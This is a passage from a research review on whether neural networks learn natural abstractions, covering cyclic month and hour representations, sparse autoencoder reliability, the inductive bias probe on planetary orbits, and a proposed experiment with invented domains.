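However, the counts that explain the circle have this pattern because of the calendar and the seasons. For example, people write about skiing and December together because snow falls in winter. A statistical origin doesn't by itself make a structure an artefact, since every learner has to learn about the world from some kind of data.

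The latent variable also nearly meets the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theory. The assumption that words are independent once we know the time of year is their mediation condition. Their redundancy condition requires longer texts, because a single mention of skiing leaves the month uncertain. But if we split a long diary entry about a winter holiday in two, each half will usually reveal the season. So the time of year is a reasonable candidate for an approximate natural latent of such texts.

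Huh and colleagues' argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis uses the same logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. They take it as a reason to expect networks to converge on a model of the world, while a sceptic takes it as a reason to think that networks only learn counts. Both readings are consistent with the formula, because it depends only on the counts and not on what caused them.

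The months form a loop partly because of nature and partly because of convention. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 formed the kind of closed curve their theory predicts, so the loop doesn't depend on dividing the year into twelve. Weekdays also form a loop in language models, but no astronomical cycle lasts exactly a week. A network trained on text could learn a circle from either kind of cycle, and we couldn't tell which kind from the circle alone.

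### Two circles with nothing in common

The same mathematics shows why two matching circles are poor evidence that a network shares anything between domains. Suppose that months and clock hours each have a circulant table, and that $M$ has the same value $c$ for every pairing of a month with an hour. If the embedding has enough numbers per word to reproduce $M$ exactly, we can compare the step from January to March with the step from one o'clock to three o'clock:

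$$(w_{\text{Mar}} - w_{\text{Jan}}) \cdot (w_{3} - w_{1}) = c - c - c + c = 0.$$

The two steps are at right angles, even if $c$ is large because months and hours both appear in texts about appointments. The embedding contains two perfect circles, but "two steps on" in one domain has nothing in common with "two steps on" in the other.

For the steps to line up, March would have to appear with three o'clock more often than with nine, April with four o'clock more often than with ten, and so on around the year. Real text connects some months with hours, but it doesn't pair the two cycles step by step. In London, for example, the sun sets at about four o'clock in December and after nine in June.

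Counts of word pairs can explain why each domain has a circle, but not why the circles would be connected, so they don't fully explain Arora and colleagues' transplants from clock prompts into calendar prompts. The similar wording of the two prompts could still account for the connection, because a language model also learns from word order and longer contexts.

### Analogies already present in the text

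Some connections between domains are in the training text because people put them there. For example, textbooks compare an electric circuit to water in pipes, with voltage corresponding to pressure. A network could learn this comparison from those passages, or from other text that uses "current" and "flow" for both subjects.

Deleting the explicit comparisons would therefore be a weak test. Karkada and colleagues report that Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tried something similar in 2020 with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Adding and subtracting these lists can complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". This still worked after the researchers removed every sentence from the training text that contained a pair of words from the analogy, such as "king" and "queen". The remaining text still contained sentences about kings and sentences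 about queens. Similarly, if we deleted every passage that mentions both plumbing and electricity, the word "current" would still connect them.

A human analogy can be true. Water and electricity, for example, obey similar equations in simple cases, which makes the comparison useful in teaching. But a network that learned the connection from people provides no independent evidence that the connection is natural.

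Other analogies hold only in part. We spend, save, waste and invest both time and money, so training on English could well lead a network to represent the two similarly. But we can't store an hour and use it next year, as we can with money. If a network used one representation of "spending" for both, that would be a concept family, but it might reflect how English speakers talk about time more than how time works.

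### Networks that save space

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers usually treat this interference as noise, which the network reduces by keeping directions apart and removes with a rectifier. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can also be useful when features tend to occur together.

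Researchers trained a small network on passages from Wikipedia. Its input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which common words were in a passage. The network had to compress this list to a much shorter one and then recover the original. When words often appear together, interference between their directions helps the network recover them. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network can point their directions partly the same way. The network recovered "Beatles" very poorly when no other word was present, but much better when the band members' surnames were there too.

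Prieto and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, like the months. What the network learned depended on how much room it had:

- With fewer than six numbers to store the twelve features, the network arranged them in a circle.
- With six to ten numbers, it put features in opposite pairs. When one member of a pair was active, the other received a negative value, which the rectifier set to zero.
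- With twelve numbers, each feature had its own direction, and the circle was gone.

The data had the same cyclic statistics throughout, so cyclic statistics alone don't guarantee a circle. Word embeddings keep the circle even with extra dimensions, because training requires the word vectors to reproduce the co-occurrence values. Prieto's network only has to recover which features are present, and with enough dimensions it can do this without representing how they are related.

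Weight decay also favours the shared arrangement. Giving each of 10,000 words a full-length direction requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, whereas projecting them onto 1,000 shared directions requires only 1,000. With 200 numbers to represent words, the Wikipedia network grouped them into clear clusters by topic. The clusters faded at 800 numbers and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This supports a limited form of the compression argument, in which pressure to save space makes a network use correlations already in the data.

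A network with too few dimensions for its features may show false signs of sharing between domains that rarely occur together. It can save space by representing two features as opposite directions on one line, which works best when they are seldom active at the same time. It might therefore put a term from chess and a term from chemistry on the same line. If steering along that line changed the output in both subjects, researchers could mistake the pairing for a shared concept. Prieto and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the arrangement they describe.

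Language models also save resources by dividing text into tokens, which keeps the vocabulary small. This division can create shared structure. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly. In its representations of US states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. A researcher who saw only that the representations of these states were close together might look for a political or geographical reason.

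### Structure that the task requires

A network can also arrange its representations in a circle when its data contain no cyclic correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were more likely to appear together than any others. The network still arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to calculate the answer.

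Prieto and colleagues found something similar in another network, which learned to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Its embeddings contained the cities' coordinates, which the researchers could read off even for cities they had not used to find where the coordinates were encoded. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the part of the embeddings that held the coordinates, and to 22%, about chance, when they removed only that part.

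Prieto and colleagues call these representations value-coding, because the network needs the value of an angle or a coordinate. Presence-coding representations only indicate that something, such as the word "March", is present. Presence-coding features form a circle because they are correlated and the network has limited room to represent them, but a value-coding circle can form without either condition.

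Llama may have both kinds of structure, one that comes from co-occurrence and one that encodes a value. The loop that Feucht and colleagues found at the word "August" could come from co-occurrence, since the model seems to answer their questions by ordinary addition. The gap that Arora and colleagues transplanted behaves more like a value, because changing it changes the answer by the corresponding number of months. They also found orderly gaps that the model does not use, so a regular shape alone does not show that a representation encodes a value. Prieto and colleagues leave open how to distinguish the two kinds in large models.

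### Interpretable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder can find entries with clear meanings even in a network that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

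To score an entry, they showed a language model passages in which the entry was active and asked for a description. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell words that activated the entry from words that didn't. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored noticeably worse in the smallest.

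A control experiment suggests that random networks do so well because they normally start from the same list of numbers each time they read a given word. When Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random list each time it appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance. With fixed lists, a random network's layers preserve enough of the consistency for an autoencoder to learn an entry for a word such as "March". That entry is easy to describe even though the network has only kept words apart.

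Many words are used in several subjects, which complicates claims about sharing. Even in a random network, an entry for "field" would be active in texts about magnets, farms and football, so its list of examples would make it look like a concept that spans three domains.

Heap and colleagues object to treating a good average score as proof that the network learned the features, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks. The entries from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders also extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

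Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders with some weights fixed at, or very close to, their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and were about as good at making targeted changes to a model's output.

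They also made artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variation in this activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The best design recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a network's activity quite well from parts that mostly don't match the features that produced it.

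### Different dictionaries for the same network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network activity, in the same order, from different random starting weights. They then matched the entries of two autoencoders' dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only 30% of entries had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. For a small Pythia model, with dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, 42% did. Even after nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in no other dictionary.

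Some of the entries without counterparts can be interpreted, so a single run misses some interpretable features. One of them, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description that predicted its activity well. How much runs disagree also depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises total activity, gave more consistent results than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of entries active.

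The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a dictionary could provide a single complete list of features that can't be divided further. They inserted entries from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, and many entries broke up into simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

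Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few active entries, so it favours the larger dictionary, although the network the autoencoder describes may represent colour and shape separately.

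The same thing could happen with months and hours. Suppose a network represents the gap separately from the domain. A small dictionary could have 14 entries: 12 for the gaps, from zero to eleven steps, and one each for "months" and "hours". A large dictionary could have 24, one for each combination of gap and domain, such as "two months" and "two hours". A researcher using the small dictionary would conclude that the network represents the gap the same way in both domains, while one using the large dictionary would conclude that it doesn't.

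A dictionary can also contain a mixture of the two. In feature absorption, which Zhang and colleagues describe mathematically, a general entry is inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific entry covers them instead. An entry for "two steps on" might then be active for hours and weekdays but not for months, where a "two months" entry replaces it. The autoencoder, rather than the network, would make the sharing look incomplete.

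### Making the dictionaries more reliable

The strongest reply to these results is that the entries that vary between runs matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, the dictionaries had only 16,384 entries, and the criterion for a match was less strict.

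Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and the stable ones more often about phrases and broader meanings.

Although the unstable entries rarely matched between runs, together they occupied much the same region of the network's activity in every run. Each run just divided this region along different directions. The table for the four seasons has a similar ambiguity, because its sine and cosine patterns have the same factor, so any other two perpendicular directions in their plane would describe the circle equally well. Two autoencoders could therefore have no matching entries for the seasons and still represent the same circle. For a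 cyclic concept, it makes more sense to compare whole planes than single entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues then collected entries from many runs, removed duplicates, and used the most stable ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable entries. Other researchers have tried training autoencoders on text that the language model generated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the autoencoder's weights.

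These methods address the disagreement between runs, but a stable entry isn't necessarily a concept. Every run might find the same entry for "field" because the word is the same in every text. A larger dictionary might also consistently divide "two steps on" into "two months" and "two hours". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for steering a model but less helpful for deciding whether two domains share a concept, since the size may determine the answer.

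Some of the evidence for sharing doesn't depend on these dictionaries. Arora and colleagues found the calendar and clock gaps without a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic did use a learned dictionary to find Claude's antonym features, and a poor dictionary could have missed other features or divided these oddly. But that would not easily explain why swapping the features between languages worked.

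## Which tests can tell a natural abstraction from an artefact?

The successful swap of Claude's antonym features doesn't show where the sharing between languages came from, or whether another network would have it too. Those questions need other tests, the weakest of which compare the match between two domains with random matches. The strongest use a domain that was absent from the network's training data.

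### Scrambled mappings

Suppose a network pairs the seven weekdays with the seven notes of the musical scale so that neighbouring days have neighbouring notes. There are $7! = 5{,}040$ ways to pair them. Monday can go with any of the seven notes, and the week can then run up the scale or down it, so 14 pairings keep all the neighbours together. A random pairing therefore preserves the cycle, up to rotation and reflection, once in $5{,}040/14 = 360$ cases. For two cycles of $n$ items, the chance is one in

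$$\frac{n!}{2n} = \frac{(n-1)!}{2},$$

which for twelve months is one in 19,958,400, or about 20 million.

A match by chance becomes more likely if we also accept pairings that are right except for two swapped items. With seven items, 22 times as many pairings then count as a match (the 21 possible swaps, plus no swap), and the probability rises to about 1 in 16. With twelve items, it rises to about 1 in 300,000.

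Searching many lists for matches weakens the evidence further. A researcher who collects 30 lists of seven things, from the colours of the rainbow to the deadly sins, can compare 435 pairs of lists. If the network's pairings were all random, there would be a 70% chance of at least one perfect match. Choosing the mapping after seeing the data is worse, because the researcher can always choose one that pairs two lists of seven in order. The 1 in 360 chance applies only if the network determines the pairing or the researcher fixes it beforehand. The remedy is to repeat the whole search, including the choice of domains, layers and mappings, on scrambled data, as Gröger and colleagues did for layers.

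A match between two circles needs a stricter control than random pairing. If we lay the circle of months over the circle of hours and turn it until the points line up, the pairing automatically preserves the cyclic order. The odds against a random pairing doing the same are 20 million to one, but beating those odds only confirms what we already knew, that both domains are circles.

A fairer comparison keeps both circles intact and varies only how they line up. There are 24 ways to line them up, so the prediction that January goes with one o'clock, February with two and so on has a 1 in 24 chance of being right by luck. If any rotation is acceptable and only the direction matters, the chance is 1 in 2.

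A more informative test is whether a step along one circle points the same way in the network's activity as a step along the other. The alignment between months and other ordered lists that appear in similar sentences, such as prices or ages, is a better baseline for this test than the alignment between random directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so even a slight alignment might look significant by comparison. Accidental alignment is more likely in a network because its activity doesn't fill its space evenly.

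Lampinen and colleagues' shuffling test for the family trees was strict in this sense, because it required a single component of the network to have matching weights for both families, so two separate copies of the tree would not pass.

Arora and colleagues calculated their baseline. Once we remove the effects of the individual months, a pattern over pairs of months is a mixture of $11 \times 11 = 121$ waves, of which 11 depend only on the gap. A random pattern therefore scores $11/121$, or about 0.09, on their measure of how closely a component follows the gap. Even the two gaps that the model doesn't use scored far above this.

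Another kind of control replaces a meaningful set of concepts with an arbitrary one. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read stories and rate them after each sentence for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and anger. The distances between emotions in the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the model's activity, and genres gave a similar result. An arbitrary set of concepts had no such clear arrangement in the ratings, so the method doesn't find order in every set of concepts. This control supports the claim that the model organises emotions, but the study did not test whether that organisation is shared between domains.

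### Ablation and transplant

Unlike scrambling, ablation can show whether the network uses a pattern, but the damage is often hard to interpret. If removing a component harms answers about both months and hours, the component might represent the gap, or something as general as the fact that the sentence is unfinished. Removing an equally large component elsewhere for comparison helps, as Feucht and colleagues did when they removed all the other neurons of the same type.

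A transplant is a more specific test because it predicts a particular wrong answer. For example, Arora and colleagues used gaps from clock prompts to shift calendar answers by the right number of months. Damage to the network, or an unrelated feature that happened to lie along the same direction, would rarely have that effect. The Gray–Scott spirals are weaker evidence, partly because there was no comparison with random directions.

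A successful transplant still doesn't reveal why the network shares the component, so similar wording and human comparisons remain possible explanations.

### Facts withheld from the second domain

If a network uses what it learned about one domain to answer questions about another, it should be able to supply facts missing from its training data. In one respect, this is a stronger test of sharing than a transplant, because the researcher doesn't have to put anything into the network.

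It only works if those facts don't follow from the rest of the second domain. Suppose we teach a network a cycle of seven invented days, one "comes after" fact at a time. If we withhold one fact, the network can find it by elimination. If we withhold three, the other four join the days into three chains, which can be linked into a cycle in only two ways. A network that has learned that the days form a cycle would then get all three missing facts right half the time by guessing. Family trees have the same problem, because a child's mother is usually the father's wife.

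The success of Hinton's network on withheld family facts is most informative when compared with the performance of a network trained on the same facts about the second family and none about the first. A further comparison should use a network trained on those facts and a scrambled version of the first family, since extra training of any kind might help.

### Text without human analogies

A network that passes all these tests may still have learned the analogy from people. To rule this out, researchers would have to train a new network on text without the analogy, which is expensive for a language model. None of the studies of months and hours in Llama did this, because they used models that were already trained.

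Words such as "current", "flow" and "resistance" can preserve the comparison between electricity and plumbing even in texts that never state it, so researchers would also have to replace these words in texts about either subject. They should then compare the resulting network with one trained on text from which they had removed an equal amount at random. Otherwise, if the network shared less between the two subjects, the reason might only be that it had learned less about electricity.

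If the sharing survived, explicit human comparisons could not be the cause. Word statistics could still be the cause, since removing the months' own counts did not remove the circle of months. Physics simulations and invented domains are easier ways to avoid the problem of human analogies.

### Other networks and new domains

Repeating a result in other networks shows that it was not an accident of one set of starting weights. The more the networks differ, the more alternative explanations this rules out. Lampinen and colleagues' 100 family-tree networks had different random starting weights but the same data and architecture. The seven models that Arora and colleagues tested had different designs, but all learned from human text.

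The hardest test uses a domain that was absent from training, because the network can't have learned a separate mechanism for it. We could describe an invented calendar of twelve periods in a prompt and ask questions that require counting around the cycle. But success might come from something more general than a concept of cycles, since Llama's adder should work for any list whose members it can number. We would therefore also need to test a scrambled calendar, in which the periods follow one another less regularly, to find out how much the familiar structure helps.

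### The inductive bias probe

A related approach gives the network a new task on the same subject. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks that predict sequences well have learned the rules that generate them. Their inductive bias probe tests how a trained network generalises from very little new data.

The researchers first specify a world model, which assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. In one example, a walker starts at the first of five places along a line. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at the second place, so they have the same state. The researchers give each place a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

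A network that generalises by place should have two properties. It should give the same answer to sequences with the same state, and it should often give different answers to sequences with different states:

$$R = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = P(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different states}).$$

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect $R$. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

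Five types of network learned to predict legal moves on the line perfectly, but their probe scores varied. A transformer scored 0.48 for $R$ and 0.68 for $D$, while an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer nearly always predicted legal moves but scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$, no better than a transformer that had learned nothing about Othello beforehand (0.71 and 0.84).

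The networks seem to have kept a summary of the legal moves rather than the full board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks were more likely to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. A summary of the legal moves is enough for the original task, so training did little to make the networks keep more information.

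### Planets without gravity

For their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It read the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could predict orbits accurately too, using the rule that they are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation, that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, explains the ellipses and applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's law.

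The inductive bias probe suggested that the model did not. After further training on simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also did poorly when trained to predict the force on each planet in our solar system from 1% of the true values.

In the best-known part of the study, they trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for a short formula that fitted the transformer's predictions for new systems. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. As a control, they used a simple method that predicts the force from the two known cases with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. The same search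 recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random selections from the same test systems, and one further-trained transformer made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search could easily return a different poor formula for each sample, so the five formulas need not reflect five laws.

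They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. The models mostly did badly at predicting the force at the other moments. The test was small, with five solar systems, and it gives little evidence about newer models.

### Objections and replies

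One possible objection is that the positions don't contain enough information to infer the force. When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on the orbit, but the force is proportional to it, so even someone who knew Newton's laws would struggle to infer the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues' procedure partly addresses this problem. In our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the larger test, they supplied two force values from every test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and found the equally wrong formula $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

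Another concern is that the probe tests a network only after further training. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites studies suggesting that such training may only put "thin wrappers" around what a network has already learned. If so, the probe should mostly reflect the original network, as Vafa and colleagues intend. But its scores depend on the amount of further training. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for $R$ and 0.36 for $D$, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Comparisons between networks given the same amount of further training are therefore more reliable than any single score. The pretrained transformer was much better than an untrained one at learning which player had more pieces on the board (96% against 75% accuracy), so it had learned something useful about the board despite its probe scores.

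The most substantial reply is *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), which found that the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues represents space poorly. The transformer divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own embedding, and the embeddings don't initially encode which bins are close together. After training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from these embeddings had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to discover a law that depends on distance.

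Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the transformers would learn to tolerate their own errors. What these transformers represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | Force on the planet ($R^2$) | Shape and direction of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
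| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer predicted a planet's long-range motion better from a hundred positions than from two. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse, as Kepler would, whereas with two it has to compute the planet's acceleration, as Newton would.

This is not a strict replication, because Liu and colleagues simplified the task and did not repeat the inductive bias probe. Every orbit in their data has the same gravitational constant and central mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. They show that one can read the force from the transformer's activity, but not that the transformer uses it.

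The ellipse is arguably the more natural abstraction, at least in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. If we split the record of one of Liu and colleagues' orbits into two halves, we can work out from either half the ellipse and when the planet passes each point on it. Once we know this, we can learn nothing more about one half from the other. The force changes from moment to moment and is not a natural latent of the two halves. So if a network learns Kepler's ellipse instead of Newton's force, that is no evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to specify a world model in advance. We can use the probe to show that a network lacks one set of concepts, but not to find out which concepts it has.

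Looking for a quantity that stays constant doesn't solve this problem. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find a quantity that stays the same along each path of a pendulum or a spring but differs between paths. The quantity they found had almost no correlation with energy ($R^2$ below 0.001) unless the networks were also given some true energy values. This can happen because any function of a constant quantity is constant too. For example, the square of the energy's distance from its average is constant along every path but can be uncorrelated with the energy.

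Bukowski and colleagues also report that, with a network that predicted accurately, a pendulum's energy varied 36,000 times as much as in the true data. The ratio is so large because the true energy hardly varies, apart from numerical error. The network's variation was about 0.02, while the energies of different pendulums differed by up to about 14.

Researchers have also tried to build more physics into training. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a planetary transformer to output each planet's angular momentum as a side task. This improved its forecasts, although it didn't use those outputs to make them. They also tested how well models learn forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. Some models did better after training without force labels on an extra objective that links changes in a body's representation to that body's own movement.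 The results suggest that training can be changed to favour physical concepts, but better readings of a physical quantity did not automatically lead to better long-range forecasts.

### Which test rules out what

Vafa and colleagues tested each domain separately, so their study is evidence about whether networks find a domain's structure, but not about whether they share that structure across domains. The probe would be easy to adapt to test this. We could train a network to attach an invented label to gaps of two months, without mentioning hours, and then check whether it applies the label to gaps of two hours.

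The table shows how far each test can rule out the main rival explanations for sharing between domains. The entries apply when researchers use the controls described above.

| Test | Chance | Word statistics | Human analogy | Saving space | Measuring tool | Published studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scrambled mappings** | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Lampinen and colleagues; Bigelow and colleagues (within a domain) |
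| **Ablation and transplant** | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Mostly | Arora and colleagues; Feucht and colleagues; Anthropic (between languages) |
| **Withheld facts** | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Hinton; Minegishi and colleagues |
| **No human analogies** | No | No | Yes | No | No | Lampinen, Minegishi, Fear and their colleagues (no human text in training) |
| **Different networks** | Mostly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Arora and colleagues (sharing in some models); Vafa and colleagues (no test of sharing) |
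| **Unseen domain** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | None of these in full; Vafa and colleagues (new tasks only) |

No single test establishes both sharing between domains and convergence between networks, so researchers who want to establish both have to run a test of sharing, such as a transplant or a withheld-facts test, in many different networks.

### A more decisive experiment

A small experiment with invented domains could combine most of these tests. The first domain has twelve made-up names and six relation words. Each relation links every name to a randomly chosen name, which gives 72 facts. The second domain has the same structure but different names, relation words and sentence patterns, and no text mentions both domains. The structure should be irregular enough that only one pairing of the names is correct, which avoids the ambiguity of circles.

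In the identical condition, the second domain is a copy of the first under a pairing withheld from the network. In the scrambled condition, the researchers shuffle the answers within each relation of the copy. This keeps each word's frequency the same but almost certainly leaves no pairing that preserves the relations.

The network trains on all the facts about the first domain and on 54 of the 72 about the second. Because the relations are random, it can work out the other 18 only by using the first domain. This is possible in principle, since 54 facts are far more than enough to identify the correct pairing. A network that guesses among the twelve names would get 1.5 of the 18 right on average, and six or more in only about one run in 400.

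The researchers would train transformers, LSTMs and state-space models (a newer type of sequence network), with 20 random starts for each type and different unrelated text mixed into each network's training. They should report how many networks succeed, not just the best result. An easier version, in which both domains use the same relation words, would check the set-up. Minegishi and colleagues' transformers could align two domains when the relation words were shared, so if the new networks fail this version too, their failure in the main experiment means little.

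After training, the researchers replace a name's component in the second domain with one from the first and check whether the network gives the answer the hidden pairing predicts. As controls, they transplant components from wrongly paired names and add random directions of the same size. Finally, they teach the network a seventh relation in the first domain only and ask about it in the second.

Before running anything, they should write down what each explanation predicts:

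| Measurement | Shared latent | Shared computation only | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld facts** | Better in the identical condition than in the scrambled one | Same in both conditions | Same in both conditions |
| **Ablating components found in the first domain** | Harms the second domain more in the identical condition | Harms the second domain in both conditions | No more harm to the second domain than from random directions |
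| **Transplants** | Give the answer for the paired name | No advantage for the paired name | No better than random directions |
| **Seventh relation** | Carries over to the paired names | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |

A "shared latent" here is a single representation of the structure that the network uses for both domains, so that what it learns about one affects its answers about the other. "Shared computation only" means that the network looks up facts in both domains with the same general machinery, such as a circuit that combines a name with a relation, but doesn't connect the facts themselves. Activity that looks similar but has none of these effects would be an artefact.

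A network might supply the withheld facts but fail the transplants because it stores the two domains in different directions. If a rotation fitted on eight of the name pairs makes transplants work for the other four, the two representations have the same shape but different formats. The researchers should count this separately from a full success. Success in only one type of network would suggest that the sharing depends on architecture.

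Because the researchers invent both domains, a clear success would show only that networks can find and share a structure without help from human language. To test this with structure from the physical world, the researchers could replace the invented facts with simulations of two systems that obey the same equation, such as heat spreading through metal and dye spreading through still water. The scrambled condition would change the second system's equation but keep the range and typical size of its values. The researchers could then leave some of the second system's starting conditions out of training and check whether training on the first system improves predictions for them.
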